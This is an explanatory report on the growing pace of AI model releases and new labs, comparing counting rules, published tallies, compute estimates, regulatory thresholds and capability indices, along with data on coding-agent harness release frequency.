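# How fast AI models and AI labs are multiplying, and whether it can last

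## What counts as a model, a release and a lab?

An AI model is a computer program that gets its abilities from training on data instead of from hand-written rules. The best-known kind is the large language model, which takes in and produces text and is used in chatbots such as ChatGPT and in tools that write software. Since 2023, companies have released new models far more often, and many new companies and institutes have started to train their own. How fast either trend looks depends a good deal on definitions. For example, a company can do one long, expensive training run, release the result in a dozen forms over six months, and announce each form as a new model. Careful observers could count that as one model or as twelve.

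### How a lab makes a model

Building a language model starts with pre-training. Engineers run an enormous amount of text through a neural network, a large web of simple calculations whose output depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. The network repeatedly predicts the next token (a word or part of one), and the training program adjusts the parameters to make the right token slightly more likely next time. The result is a base model, which can continue almost any text plausibly but makes a poor assistant because it may respond to a question with a list of further questions.

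The Chinese company DeepSeek has published unusually detailed accounts of this process. Its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes pre-training a network of 671 billion parameters on 14.8 trillion tokens, which took a little under two months on a cluster of 2,048 Nvidia chips.

Labs and regulators measure the size of such a run by its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations it takes, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Developers often don't publish the figure, so outsiders estimate it. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a public database of AI models, sets out the usual method in its guide *Estimation*. Passing one token through the network takes about two operations per parameter, and working out the adjustments afterwards takes about four more, so training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens. DeepSeek-V3 uses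 only 37 billion of its parameters for any one token, so the estimate for its 14.8 trillion training tokens is 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

Post-training then turns the base model into something people can use. In supervised fine-tuning, the lab trains the model on sample requests paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, a program or a second model scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. For DeepSeek-V3, post-training took only 5,000 of the 2.788 million chip-hours. DeepSeek estimates the total cost at $5.576 million, assuming a rental price of $2 per chip-hour and excluding earlier research and trial runs.

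Many labs then make smaller or cheaper versions. One method is distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of another, usually larger, model. A second is to store each parameter with fewer digits, so that the same model runs on less hardware.

Testing overlaps with all of this. Labs run their models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of problems, and check how they respond to dangerous or abusive requests. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) reports safety results for the reasoning model R1 on six public benchmarks, on DeepSeek's own test questions, in several languages and against "jailbreaks" (prompts written to get around a model's safety training). DeepSeek ran the comparisons with and without the filter that screens answers on its website, which is a separate system that people who download the model do not get.

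A distinct model counts as released on the date the public or paying customers can first use it. The lab can offer it inside a product such as a chatbot, through an API (an interface that lets other companies' software call the model), or as weights, the file of trained parameters. If anyone can download the weights and run or adapt them, the model is open-weight. After release, the lab pays for inference, the computing needed to answer users, for as long as it keeps the model in service.

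Eventually the lab withdraws the model, often to free up chips for its successor, and customers who built on it have to switch to another. The lab can stop hosting an open-weight model, but it cannot recall the copies that other people hold.

### One base model, many releases

DeepSeek built two reasoning models, R1-Zero and R1, from the V3 base model. For R1-Zero, an experimental model, its researchers skipped supervised fine-tuning and went straight to reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and logic problems with checkable answers. Accuracy on the AIME, an American mathematics contest for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. But R1-Zero's answers were hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese mid-answer. The researchers therefore made R1 from the same base, with several alternating rounds of supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement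 learning. R1 scored 79.8% on the AIME, compared with 39.2% for V3. Training both reasoning models, including preparing examples, took 147,000 chip-hours, or $294,000 at the same rental price, about a twentieth of the cost of V3.

*Assembly of Experts* (Klagges, Dahlke and colleagues, 2025) lists six models that DeepSeek released on the V3 design in about six months: V3 in December 2024, R1 and R1-Zero in January 2025, an improved V3 in March, and a model for formal mathematical proofs and an updated R1 in May. DeepSeek also distilled R1 into six smaller models, of 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters. The V3 and R1 models contributed to each other's training. DeepSeek used an early member of the R1 series to improve V3's reasoning during post-training, and later used some of V3's fine-tuning data to train R1.

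Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), which forecasts how many large models developers will train, counts distinct training runs and leaves out post-training runs on top of them. It therefore counts V3 and R1 as one model. Epoch AI leaves out post-trained variants because there may be a great many of them and nobody can track them all. It concedes that some could matter in their own right, and R1 is a clear example. The rule is useful for estimating how many big training runs the world's chips are supporting, but it is a poor guide to how often customers, competitors and safety testers have something new to deal with.

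European regulators have adopted a rule close to Epoch AI's. Under the guidelines to the EU's AI Act, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), further work by the original developer counts as part of the same model, whether it happens before or after the model goes on sale. An outsider who modifies a model becomes responsible for a new one only after using more than a third of the original's training compute, a threshold that the European Commission's *General FAQ* describes as exceptional. If chip-hours are a fair proxy for compute, an outside company could have turned V3 into R1, doubling its score on a hard mathematics test, while staying far below that threshold.

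California's frontier AI law, SB 53, instead covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) notes that this total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A developer could therefore cross the threshold by post-training an old base model for long enough.

### Labs, and companies that build on them

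A lab is an organisation that trains its own models. Thousands of other companies sell AI products by writing software around a model they didn't train, which they either pay a lab to access or download as open weights. A neolab is a research-led AI company founded since about 2023, often by people from the large labs, that raises large sums before it has a product.

The definition leaves some cases unclear. Many companies post-train somebody else's open-weight model, so they do train something, but another organisation paid for most of the computing. DeepSeek did this when it built its six small models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama models. The EU's one-third rule and SB 53 both draw the line by compute. SB 53 applies to developers that "trained or initiated the training" of a model above its threshold, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

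TNG, a German consultancy, went further and made a new model without any training. Klagges and colleagues at TNG replaced some of the parameters in the March version of V3 with R1's, which was possible because the two networks have the same structure. Their hybrid, Chimera, scored about as well as R1 on their tests while producing about 40% fewer tokens, so it cost less to run. By late May 2025 it was processing close to 5 billion tokens a day on one hosting service. Chimera is a release by any ordinary standard, so a company doesn't have to be a lab to release a model.

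### Four ways of counting

Different counting rules can give very different totals for the same family of models. The table applies several rules to everything DeepSeek released under the V3 and R1 names between December 2024 and May 2025, with Chimera added in the last row.

| What one counts | Total |
|---|---|
| Models above 10^25 FLOP | 0 |
| Distinct large pre-training runs (Epoch AI's rule) | 1 |
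| Flagships | 2 to 4, depending on whether updates count |
| DeepSeek's full-size models | 6 |
| The same, plus the six distilled models | 12 |
| The same, plus Chimera | 13 |

The most widely used data come from Epoch AI's list of notable models. According to Epoch AI's *Inclusion*, its guide to what goes into the database, a model qualifies if it meets any one of these tests:

- more than 5,000 academic citations
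- a training cost above $1 million in 2023 dollars, or 1% of the cost of the most expensive model so far, whichever is greater
- more than a million monthly users
- the best performance of its time on a recognised benchmark
- historical importance
- comparable standing in the judgement of Epoch AI's staff

The database holds 3,731 models, of which 1,128 have met at least one test.

These criteria favour large and famous models. In May 2025, Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models that had probably used more than 10^23 FLOP, and only 156 of them were notable. Recent models are also undercounted, because citations take years to build up and Epoch AI can take months to add less prominent models. According to Epoch AI's *Records*, each model in the database has one date, which may mark its publication, announcement or release, and some of the models never became available to the public.

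Even a count of models above a compute threshold depends on estimates and judgment. In a list that runs to about the middle of 2025, Epoch AI identified 33 models above 10^25 FLOP, the level at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk", and could not rule out another 22. It inferred the compute of many of these models from their benchmark scores, a method that on average comes within a factor of 2.2 of the true figure. For estimates it labels speculative, it allows a margin of about thirty times in either direction. The rule against counting variants is also hard to apply to secretive companies. OpenAI's o1 and o3 are listed separately from GPT-4o, although Epoch AI thinks OpenAI probably built both on a model at least as capable as GPT-4o. If OpenAI had published as much as DeepSeek, Epoch AI might have merged some of those entries. DeepSeek-V3, at around 3 × 10^24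 FLOP, falls below the threshold, although R1, which DeepSeek built on it, matched o1 on the AIME.

A third approach is to count listings on a marketplace such as OpenRouter, which gives programmers access to many companies' models through one account. This comes closest to what a customer sees. It includes the small versions, dated updates and outside adaptations that Epoch AI leaves out, which inflates the number of new models, but it omits models available only in a company's own app. Counting from today's catalogue also misses models that have since been removed, which understates the number for earlier years.

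Finally, some people compile lists of flagships by hand. A flagship is the model that a lab presents as its strongest generally available one. These lists are short enough to check entry by entry, and they cover the releases that customers and rivals react to most. But they depend on the compiler's judgement about which labs to include and whether a point update is a new flagship, and a lab can produce an extra flagship by changing how it describes its products. A frontier model is one at or near the highest capability available from any lab when it appears, so a small lab's flagship may be nowhere near the frontier. Epoch AI uses "frontier" more narrowly, for models that ranked in the top five (*Records*) or top ten (*Data on AI Models*, 2025) by training compute when they came out.

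There are two ways to average the time between releases. The per-lab interval is the average number of days between one lab's successive releases, and the pooled interval is the average number of days between successive releases across several labs. Because release rates add up, the pooled interval P is related to the per-lab intervals T by 1/P = 1/T₁ + 1/T₂ + …, with one term for each lab. Four labs that each release a model every 120 days have a pooled interval of 30 days. If four more labs join at the same pace, the pooled interval drops to 15 days, even though no lab has sped up. Headlines about a new model every few days usually refer to the pooled interval, and part of any fall in it comes from the growing number of labs.

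### What "sustainable" means

Whether this pace can last is really four questions, and the answers need not agree.

- **Technical:** Will there be enough chips, electricity and training time for labs to keep producing models at this rate? The answer may differ between base models and the releases built on them, since post-training R1 took so much less computing than pre-training V3.
- **Financial:** Can labs pay for it? A model has to earn its cost before a successor replaces it, or investors have to cover the difference, and neolabs depend on investors from the start.
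- **Commercial:** Can customers keep up? Every switch to a new model costs a business some work in testing and adjustment, and at some point the improvement may not be worth it.
- **Oversight:** Can the people who test and regulate models examine each one properly in the time they have?

Cheap post-training causes the numbers of models, releases and labs to diverge. It makes frequent releases easier to produce and fund, and gives customers and safety testers more to examine.

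## How fast are new models and products arriving?

In the autumn of 2026, a leading AI lab typically released a new model every three to seven weeks, and the leading labs together released one every few days. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, used to release a flagship model only every few years, as Segreto notes in *The Release Clock* (2026). Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was updating them about every four months in 2024, according to *全球大模型进入“月更”期 中美AI企业卷入“无限游戏* in the Singapore newspaper Lianhe Zaobao.

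Published estimates for 2026 range from one new model every two days to one every 51 days. The people who compiled them were mostly watching the same launches, but they included different labs and used different thresholds for what counts. Some also measured each lab separately, while others pooled them.

### The published counts

The most widely shared figure covers only OpenAI and Anthropic. An animated chart that drew close to a million views on X on 22 September 2026 showed the two companies releasing a major model every 73 days in 2023 and every 18 days in 2026, based on 42 models since the launch of ChatGPT. The Chinese article that describes it, ifeng's *平均6天一个新旗舰！大模型更新快到人类跟不上了* (2026), doesn't name the chart's maker or most of the models on it. But ifeng's own tally is similar, with eight Anthropic flagships and six from OpenAI between 1 January and 22 September, or one every 19 days.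 Sullivan (2026), in the American magazine Fast Company, gives the same counts. ifeng also counted at least 28 flagships from ten Chinese companies, which makes about one new flagship every six days across all twelve companies.

Segreto's count of flagship text and reasoning models starts in March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, and covers seven labs: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Elon Musk's xAI (now SpaceXAI), and the Chinese labs DeepSeek and Moonshot. They released 8 flagships in the rest of 2023, 12 in 2024, 24 in 2025 and 23 in the first half of 2026. The average gap between releases fell from 38 days to 29, then 14, then 8.

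Mehmet Baykar keeps a broader public tracker of language models from ten labs. Keenable's *From one frontier model every 17 days to one every 4* (2026) analyses that tracker. The company's software wrote the analysis at a user's request, and Keenable does not vouch for it. The tracker leaves out fine-tuned variants, image and audio models and research checkpoints, but its totals are still several times Segreto's. It lists 21 releases in 2023, 55 in 2024 and 84 in 2025, or one every 17.4, 6.6 and 4.3 days respectively. By 31 July 2026 Baykar had listed another 55, one every 3.9 days.

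The most recent count, *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026) in the Hindi newspaper Amar Ujala, lists 44 models that four American companies released between the start of 2026 and 18 November, an average of one every 7.3 days. OpenAI released 14, Anthropic 12, Google 11 and Meta 7.

Nikkei, a Japanese business newspaper, tracked how often five American and four Chinese companies each updated their high-performance models. Since April 2026 the companies have averaged 44 days between updates, a third of the previous average, according to Sina's *中美AI模型开发周期缩短至1/3，平均44天* (2026). In October Nikkei reported that ten leading Chinese companies together released 16 newly developed models in September, or one every 1.9 days, according to UDN's *不聽美企喊放慢？*, a Taiwanese report.

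One widely cited count of notable AI models has fallen since 2023. Stanford HAI's latest yearly survey, the *AI Index Report 2026*, lists 119 for 2023, 98 for 2024 and 95 for 2025.

| Who counted | Which labs | What qualified | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unnamed chart-maker, via ifeng | OpenAI and Anthropic | "Major" models | One every 73 days (2023), 18 days (2026) |
| ifeng | The same two, then ten Chinese companies as well | Flagships | One every 19 days for the two, about 6 days for all twelve (to 22 September 2026) |
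| Sullivan | OpenAI and Anthropic, separately | Flagships | Anthropic: 46 days, then 26; OpenAI: 46 days, then 51 (first and second halves of 2026) |
| Segreto | Seven American and Chinese labs | Flagship text and reasoning models | One every 38 days (2023), 29 (2024), 14 (2025), 8 (first half of 2026) |
| Baykar, via Keenable | Ten labs | Public frontier language models | One every 17.4 days (2023), 6.6 (2024), 4.3 (2025), 3.9 (to July 2026) |
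| Amar Ujala | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta | Main proprietary models, small ones included | One every 7.3 days (to 18 November 2026) |
| Nikkei, via Sina | Five American and four Chinese companies, separately | High-performance models | 44 days per company since April 2026 |
| Nikkei, via UDN | Ten Chinese companies | Newly developed models, including image and voice | One every 1.9 days (September 2026) |
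| Stanford HAI | Every organisation in the world | Epoch AI's notable models | 119 (2023), 98 (2024), 95 (2025) |

### Why the totals differ

The count of OpenAI's releases in 2026 depends heavily on what qualifies as a new model. Sullivan counts six flagships up to late September. Amar Ujala names eleven OpenAI models from January to September, because it includes cheaper models such as GPT-5.4 mini and lists each member of a family separately. In July, for example, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in three versions named Sol, Terra and Luna, which can be counted as one launch or three.

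The counts differ more over several years. *Plotting AI model release cadence* (2026) counts 24 major releases from OpenAI and Anthropic between the start of 2023 and the middle of 2026. The chart on X lists 42 for the same two companies, and Baykar's tracker lists 90. The three lists cover slightly different periods, but this explains little of the difference, since only eight of the tracker's 223 entries, from all ten labs, predate 2023.

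The counts for September 2026 also follow different rules. Nikkei's 16 Chinese models include image and voice generators but exclude any that a company adapted from another firm's model. NDTV's *Despite Warnings Global AI Development Is Racing On* counts 10 to 12 or more "models, variants, and specialized reasoning sub-tiers" from five American labs. Together these make at least 26 releases in 30 days, close to one a day, but because the total mixes incompatible rules, it can't be compared with Segreto's eight days, which covers only flagships.

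Some lists are also incomplete. UDN cites BenchLM, a website that evaluates AI models, as counting 2 language models from eight Chinese companies in the first quarter of 2026, 17 in the second and 20 in the third. But ifeng reports that four Chinese companies released flagships in the week before the Spring Festival in February, and Moonshot had already released Kimi K2.5 in January. The first-quarter figure is therefore probably too low, and the rise from 2 to 17 reflects BenchLM's coverage more than Chinese labs' output. The rise from 17 to 20 is a more believable guide to the trend. BenchLM's total of 59 American models for the nine months, about 50% more than the 39 Chinese ones, may have similar gaps.

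The mean and median gaps between launches can also differ, because labs often launch in clusters, as the Chinese companies did in February and again between 20 and 24 April. If labs released a model on each of the first four days of a month and then nothing until the 31st, the gaps would be 1, 1, 1 and 27 days, giving a median of 1 day and a mean of 7.5. The median describes how soon the next launch usually follows the last one, but estimating the number of launches in a year requires the mean. Segreto's figures for the first half of 2026 are close, with a mean of 8 days and a median of 7.

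### How adding labs shortens the interval

The interval between releases across a list of labs gets shorter as labs are added. By ifeng's figures, the interval over the same nine months was 19 days for OpenAI and Anthropic together, and about six days with ten Chinese companies added. The two American labs' schedules were the same in both calculations.

According to Sullivan's figures, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a flagship every 46 days in the first half of 2026, so together they released one every 46/2 = 23 days. In the second half, up to late September, Anthropic's interval fell to 26 days while OpenAI's rose to 51. Together they released 1/26 + 1/51 ≈ 0.058 flagships a day, or one every 17 days. Their combined interval was a quarter shorter even though OpenAI had slowed down. This calculation works only with mean intervals, because medians don't combine in the same way.

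A new lab can shorten the pooled interval between releases even more. If a third lab had joined them in the first half of the year, also releasing every 46 days, the interval would have dropped from 23 days to 15, a larger fall than Anthropic produced by nearly doubling its release rate.

More labs now have models near the frontier. In July 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, found that six labs had a model scoring above 50 on its Intelligence Index: Anthropic, OpenAI, Moonshot, SpaceXAI, Meta and the Chinese company Zhipu (also known as Z.ai). For most of the time since late 2022, one or two labs at a time had led the index. The pooled interval between releases near the frontier would therefore have shrunk in 2026 even if every lab had kept to its old schedule.

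Sullivan's averages rest on few launches, so they can change quickly. A lab that releases a flagship every 51 days releases only one or two in the 12 weeks from the start of July to late September. Anthropic's 26-day pace did not last for its top models. The next one, Claude Fable 5.2, came out 48 days after Claude Opus 5.5, on 9 November according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026).

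A single company can also release models more often without updating any one product line faster. Anthropic released Opus 4.8 on 28 May 2026, Opus 5 on 24 July and Opus 5.5 on 22 September, 57 and 60 days apart. According to Lianhe Zaobao, Anthropic's update cycle in the second half of 2025 was two months, so Opus models alone were arriving no more often than the company's updates had a year earlier. But between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, Anthropic also released Fable 5 and Sonnet 5, from two other product lines, and the shortest gap between launches fell to two weeks. A lab that updates each of three product lines every 60 days averages a release every 20 days. According to Sullivan, the time between completely new flagships barely changed at either Anthropic or OpenAI during 2026.

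### Are individual labs getting faster?

Answering this requires a fixed list of labs, which Nikkei's nine-company average uses. Its fall to a third of the earlier figure implies that these companies used to take about 130 days between updates. Sina doesn't give the dates of the earlier period, so the size of the change is hard to check.

By Segreto's count, seven labs released 24 flagships in 2025, which works out to one every 106 days for the average lab. In the first half of 2026 they released 23, or one every 55 days. Nikkei and Segreto included different labs and looked at slightly different months, but both sets of figures put the average lab at about one release every 50 days in 2026, nearly twice its earlier pace or faster.

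Some labs sped up far more than the average. Zhipu released GLM-4 in January 2024 and took 18 months to follow it with GLM-4.5. It released GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026, two months after GLM-5.2. Moonshot released new versions of its Kimi model in January, April, June and July 2026, so the gap fell from three months to one. However, *Plotting AI model release cadence*, published in June, found that Anthropic and OpenAI were speeding up but Google, Meta and DeepSeek were not.

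Total releases also seem to have been levelling off by the middle of 2026. Baykar's count grew 2.6 times between 2023 and 2024 and about 1.5 times between 2024 and 2025. The 55 releases up to July 2026 would amount to about 94 over a full year, only 12% more than in 2025. In Artificial Analysis's model catalogue, the investor Tunguz found no upward trend in monthly releases from major labs after November 2025. Large improvements at the frontier, of three points or more on the Intelligence Index, typically came about three and a half months apart.

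The pace at which new models take first place on a benchmark has also been uneven. Keenable's analysis uses one index, on which 27 models have taken the outright lead, and averages the gaps over the five latest leaders. The average fell from 147 days at the end of 2024 to 16 at the end of 2025, then rose to 28 by July 2026. New models were still taking the lead about five times as often as at the end of 2024.

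This is hard to reconcile with Segreto's numbers, in which flagships arrived almost twice as fast in early 2026 as in 2025. Labs may now be updating their best models more often and releasing fewer small ones. Labs, or the people who keep the lists, may also be using the word "flagship" more loosely. Both explanations may be true, and the published lists aren't enough to tell.

The autumn brought another burst. Amar Ujala counts 12 releases from its four companies between 7 October and 18 November, one every 3.6 days, compared with one every 8.7 days earlier in the year. Google alone accounts for four of them, because it brought out a complete range of Gemini 4 models (Argon, Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon). TecAdmin lists eight models from four companies between 9 and 18 November:

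- 9 November: Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 (Anthropic)
- 10 November: Gemini 4 Carbon (Google)
- 12 November: Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google)
- 16 November: Qwen4-Max (Alibaba)
- 17 November: GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI)
- 18 November: Gemini 4 Neon (Google)

Even over these ten days, the total depends on what is counted. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model with different safeguards, and only organisations that Anthropic has vetted can use Mythos. So companies launched eight products on six separate days, but at most seven new models. Global Times' *China’s full-stack AI ecosystem matures* reports that by early December two Chinese companies had also released models, MiniMax with M4 and China Telecom with Xing4.1-Preview. Six busy weeks are too few to show whether the pace has increased or this is one of the industry's usual clusters of releases.

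### Why the AI Index shows a fall

The AI Index takes its totals from Epoch AI's list of notable models. The number rose from 50 in 2020 to 119 in 2023, then fell to 98 in 2024 and 95 in 2025. Of the 2025 models, 50 came from the United States, 30 from China and 5 from South Korea.

The Index includes the labs that release most often, listing 19 notable models from OpenAI in 2025, 12 from Google and 7 from Anthropic. The seven labs on Segreto's list have 53 in total, more than twice the 24 flagships Segreto counted that year. But the Index also covers universities, smaller companies and every other kind of AI, so a fall there can cancel out a rise at the big labs.

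The drop in notable models between 2023 and 2024 seems to have come entirely from outside industry. Companies produced 60% of notable models in 2023 and nearly 90% in 2024, according to a Scientific American article on the previous edition of the Index. Applied to the latest totals, those shares give roughly 71 company models in 2023 and 88 in 2024, followed by 87 in 2025. Models from everyone else fell from nearly 50 in 2023 to about ten in 2024. The calculation is rough because Epoch AI has changed its totals since the earlier edition.

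Few AI models qualify as notable in any year. Epoch AI's full database has 944 models from 2024, according to Malik's *70 Years of AI*, while its notable list has 98. One of Epoch AI's tests for notability is a training cost of at least 1% of the record, so the threshold rises as the biggest models get more expensive. Malik gives the highest training cost in the data as $388 million, which puts the threshold at nearly $4 million. A lab that releases a cheap update every month may add nothing to the notable list unless an update sets a record or attracts a great many users.

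The small fall between 2024 and 2025 may disappear, because the figures for recent years keep growing after publication. Stanford HAI used a copy of the data dated 12 February 2026, only six weeks after the end of 2025. Epoch AI updates its database every day and warns that the database depends on what companies make public. Our World in Data also warns that its *Number of large-scale AI systems released per year*, which uses Epoch AI's data on large models, may be missing models from secretive developers.

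The revisions can be large, as the figures for 2024 show. The 2025 edition of the AI Index credited the United States with 40 notable models in 2024, China with 15 and Europe with 3. The 2026 edition reports that output fell in all major regions in 2025, to 50 American models and 30 Chinese ones, so the 2024 totals must now be above 50 and 30. Epoch AI must therefore have added at least 11 American and 16 Chinese models to the 2024 list after the first count, more than doubling China's total.

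Comparing each year's first count shows a rise instead of a fall. The United States, China and Europe together had 58 notable models in the first count for 2024 and 82 in the first count for 2025, about 40% more. Some of that rise may come from Epoch AI finding Chinese models more quickly. But if Epoch AI adds just four models to the 2025 total and leaves 2024 unchanged, the reported fall will become a rise.

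The AI Index also stops at the end of 2025. The fastest pace in Segreto's and Nikkei's counts comes after that, so it doesn't conflict with the Index. Between 2023 and 2025, however, the flagship counts rose while the Index's count fell, because a handful of labs were releasing more while many other organisations dropped off the Index's list.

### Coding agents

The software around the models changes faster than the models do. A coding agent is a program that uses a language model to read, write and test code. The rest of the program, which researchers call the harness, gives the model instructions, runs the commands the model generates, and returns the results. A company can release a new version of the agent by changing only the harness, which doesn't require a training run.

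*Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens. The researchers, at Queen's University in Canada, compared the public release histories of five open-source harnesses with those of two established programming tools, VS Code (Microsoft's code editor) and GitHub CLI (a command-line program), from March 2025 to February 2026. All five harnesses appeared between April and November 2025. The study excludes closed products such as Anthropic's Claude Code because their code isn't public.

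| Program | Releases in the period | Releases per week | Median gap | Code changes per release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode (Anomaly) | 716 | 18.0 | 3 hours | 13 |
| Codex (OpenAI) | 518 | 12.4 | 5 hours | 7 |
| Gemini CLI (Google) | 330 | 10.3 | 5 hours | 14 |
| Qwen Code (Alibaba) | 288 | 10.0 | 14 hours | 14 |
| OpenHands CLI (OpenHands) | 19 | 1.5 | 5 days | 13 |
| VS Code (comparison) | 40 | 0.8 | 7 days | 421 |
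| GitHub CLI (comparison) | 33 | 0.6 | 11 days | 52 |

The study's main result is that harnesses release 13 to 28 times as often as traditional open-source projects. The lower figure compares Qwen Code with VS Code, and the higher one compares OpenCode with GitHub CLI. OpenHands CLI falls well below that range, releasing about twice as often as the comparison programs. Two comparison projects are also weak evidence for a claim about ordinary software in general.

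OpenCode's releases were also clustered. The median gap between releases was about three hours, but 716 releases in 278 days give a mean gap of more than nine hours. The developers evidently released several versions in quick succession, perhaps to fix the previous one, and then paused.

Much of the difference comes from how many changes developers put in each release. VS Code's programmers made 48 code changes a day, more than OpenCode's 34, but saved up over 400 of them for each release. The harness developers released after every 7 to 14 changes. The count also seems to include a lot of preview versions. For a later experiment, the researchers excluded previews and automatic nightly builds from Qwen Code's history, which left 43 stable versions out of 288 releases. That is about 1.5 stable versions a week, only about twice as many as VS Code.

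Most of these programs also settled into a steady release pace instead of speeding up. Gemini CLI slowed down after its first few months, while OpenCode and Codex maintained or increased their pace.

Frequent updates didn't make Qwen Code noticeably better at fixing bugs. Ben Sghaier and colleagues ran 35 successive versions with the same language model on 50 real bug-fixing tasks, twice each. They found no statistically significant improvement in the share of bugs fixed, while the later versions used nearly twice as many tokens.

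## How much of each release is new?

Labs announce a model that took a year of work much as they announce last month's model at a lower price. They usually describe what a new model can do and say little about how they made it, so outsiders have to infer how much has changed. The releases of 2026 fall into five kinds, and some belong to more than one.

### Five kinds of release

The most expensive kind of release has a new base model, which needs a new pre-training run. Labs seldom confirm that they have trained one. According to ifeng, relaying a CNBC report, OpenAI described GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September, as the result of years of research and heavy investment, which doesn't establish whether it trained the network from scratch. DeepSeek discloses more, so outsiders can make better estimates. Epoch AI puts the training compute of DeepSeek's models from V3 to V3.2 at 3.4 to 4.2 ×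 10^24 FLOP, a narrow range that fits one base model with varying amounts of later training. Its estimate for V4 Pro, from April 2026, is 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, so DeepSeek almost certainly trained a new base.

Much more often, a lab trains an existing model further and gives it a higher number. In one clear case, OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but held it back over safety problems, reworked it for a month, and released it on 17 November as GPT-6.2 Astra, according to *从“交卷”到“交差”，大模型撞上“发布膨胀”* (Xia, 2026) on the Chinese technology site TMTPost. Google probably made its smaller Flash models this way too. Gemini 3.6, 3.7 and 3.8 Flash came out within about six weeks, between 21 July and 2 September, while pre-training alone took nearly two months for DeepSeek-V3. The dates don't prove this, because a lab can have several training runs going at once.

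A third kind is a smaller or cheaper version of a flagship. On 22 September, 19 days after GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which Sullivan describes as faster, cheaper models that bring Astra's advances to everyday use. GPT-5.6 had come in a similar range, with Sol the most powerful, Luna built for speed and Terra in between, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). Google's four Gemini 4 models share a version number and may have a common origin, but they are named after chemical elements, so a buyer can't tell from the names which is largest or whether Google trained them separately.

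Labs also cut prices when they release a model under a new name. GPT-6.2 Astra costs $8 per million tokens of input and $40 per million of output, 20% less than GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic says Claude Opus 5.5 costs about 40% less to run than Opus 5. With Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic cut by 75% the charge for re-reading text that the model has already processed, according to Parekh (2026), in *‘New and Improved’ in AI Models, Anthropic, OpenAI & Google*. All three releases changed more than the price. Anthropic also says that Opus 5.5 matches Fable 5.1 on most tasks, and that Fable 5.1 more than doubled its predecessor's score on a test of scientific work.

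The last kind is a specialised version, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 Code, both for programming. Sometimes only the safeguards differ, as with Anthropic's Fable and Mythos.

### Entirely new flagships

Labs released entirely new flagships at the same pace as before in 2026, while total releases rose. Sullivan writes that many of the extra releases repackaged an earlier flagship, often at a new price. Sullivan counts GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and Opus 5.5 among these, but considers SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7, released a day earlier, entirely new. This classification is a journalist's judgement, and Sullivan gives no figures for the time between new flagships.

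Whole-number versions provide a rough check over a longer period. Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus in February 2024, Opus 4 in May 2025 and Opus 5 in July 2026. The gaps between these generations were similar, at 448 and 428 days, but the number of Opus updates released between them rose from zero to five. OpenAI's generations came faster, with 877 days between GPT-4 and GPT-5 and 392 between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra. Companies choose version numbers partly for marketing, so a whole number doesn't guarantee a new base model.

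### Measuring what a release adds

A better test is how much more capable each model is than the last. No single benchmark can do this for long, because models eventually score close to 100% and become impossible to tell apart. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines more than 50 benchmarks into one score. Its method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) and builds on item response theory, which schools use to compare students who took different exams.

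Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability (its ECI score), D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, which determines how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. Epoch AI estimates all three together from models' benchmark scores, without using release dates or training compute. A model needs at least four benchmark scores between 10% and 90% to be included.

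Epoch AI arbitrarily sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only the differences between scores are meaningful. The benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI are equally difficult on this scale, but ARC-AGI has a much steeper slope. A model that improves from 140 to 150 should go from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of 5 points roughly matched a doubling of the time horizon measured by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The time horizon is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time.

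The index also shares the weaknesses of benchmarks. Epoch AI warns that developers can tune models to do well on particular tests, and that a specialised model may score low despite excelling in its own field. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the ECI to IQ and argues that the size of a "point" depends on modelling assumptions, so 10 points may not mean the same improvement everywhere on the scale.

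### Does capability rise with the release rate?

Progress on the ECI sped up in 2024. Epoch AI first estimated that the best score rose about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 afterwards. It later separated the models by type, using data from September 2026, and found a rise of 6 points a year for ordinary models and 14 for reasoning models, which work through a problem in intermediate steps before answering. OpenAI released the first reasoning model in September 2024, so the date of the change depends partly on how one divides the data.

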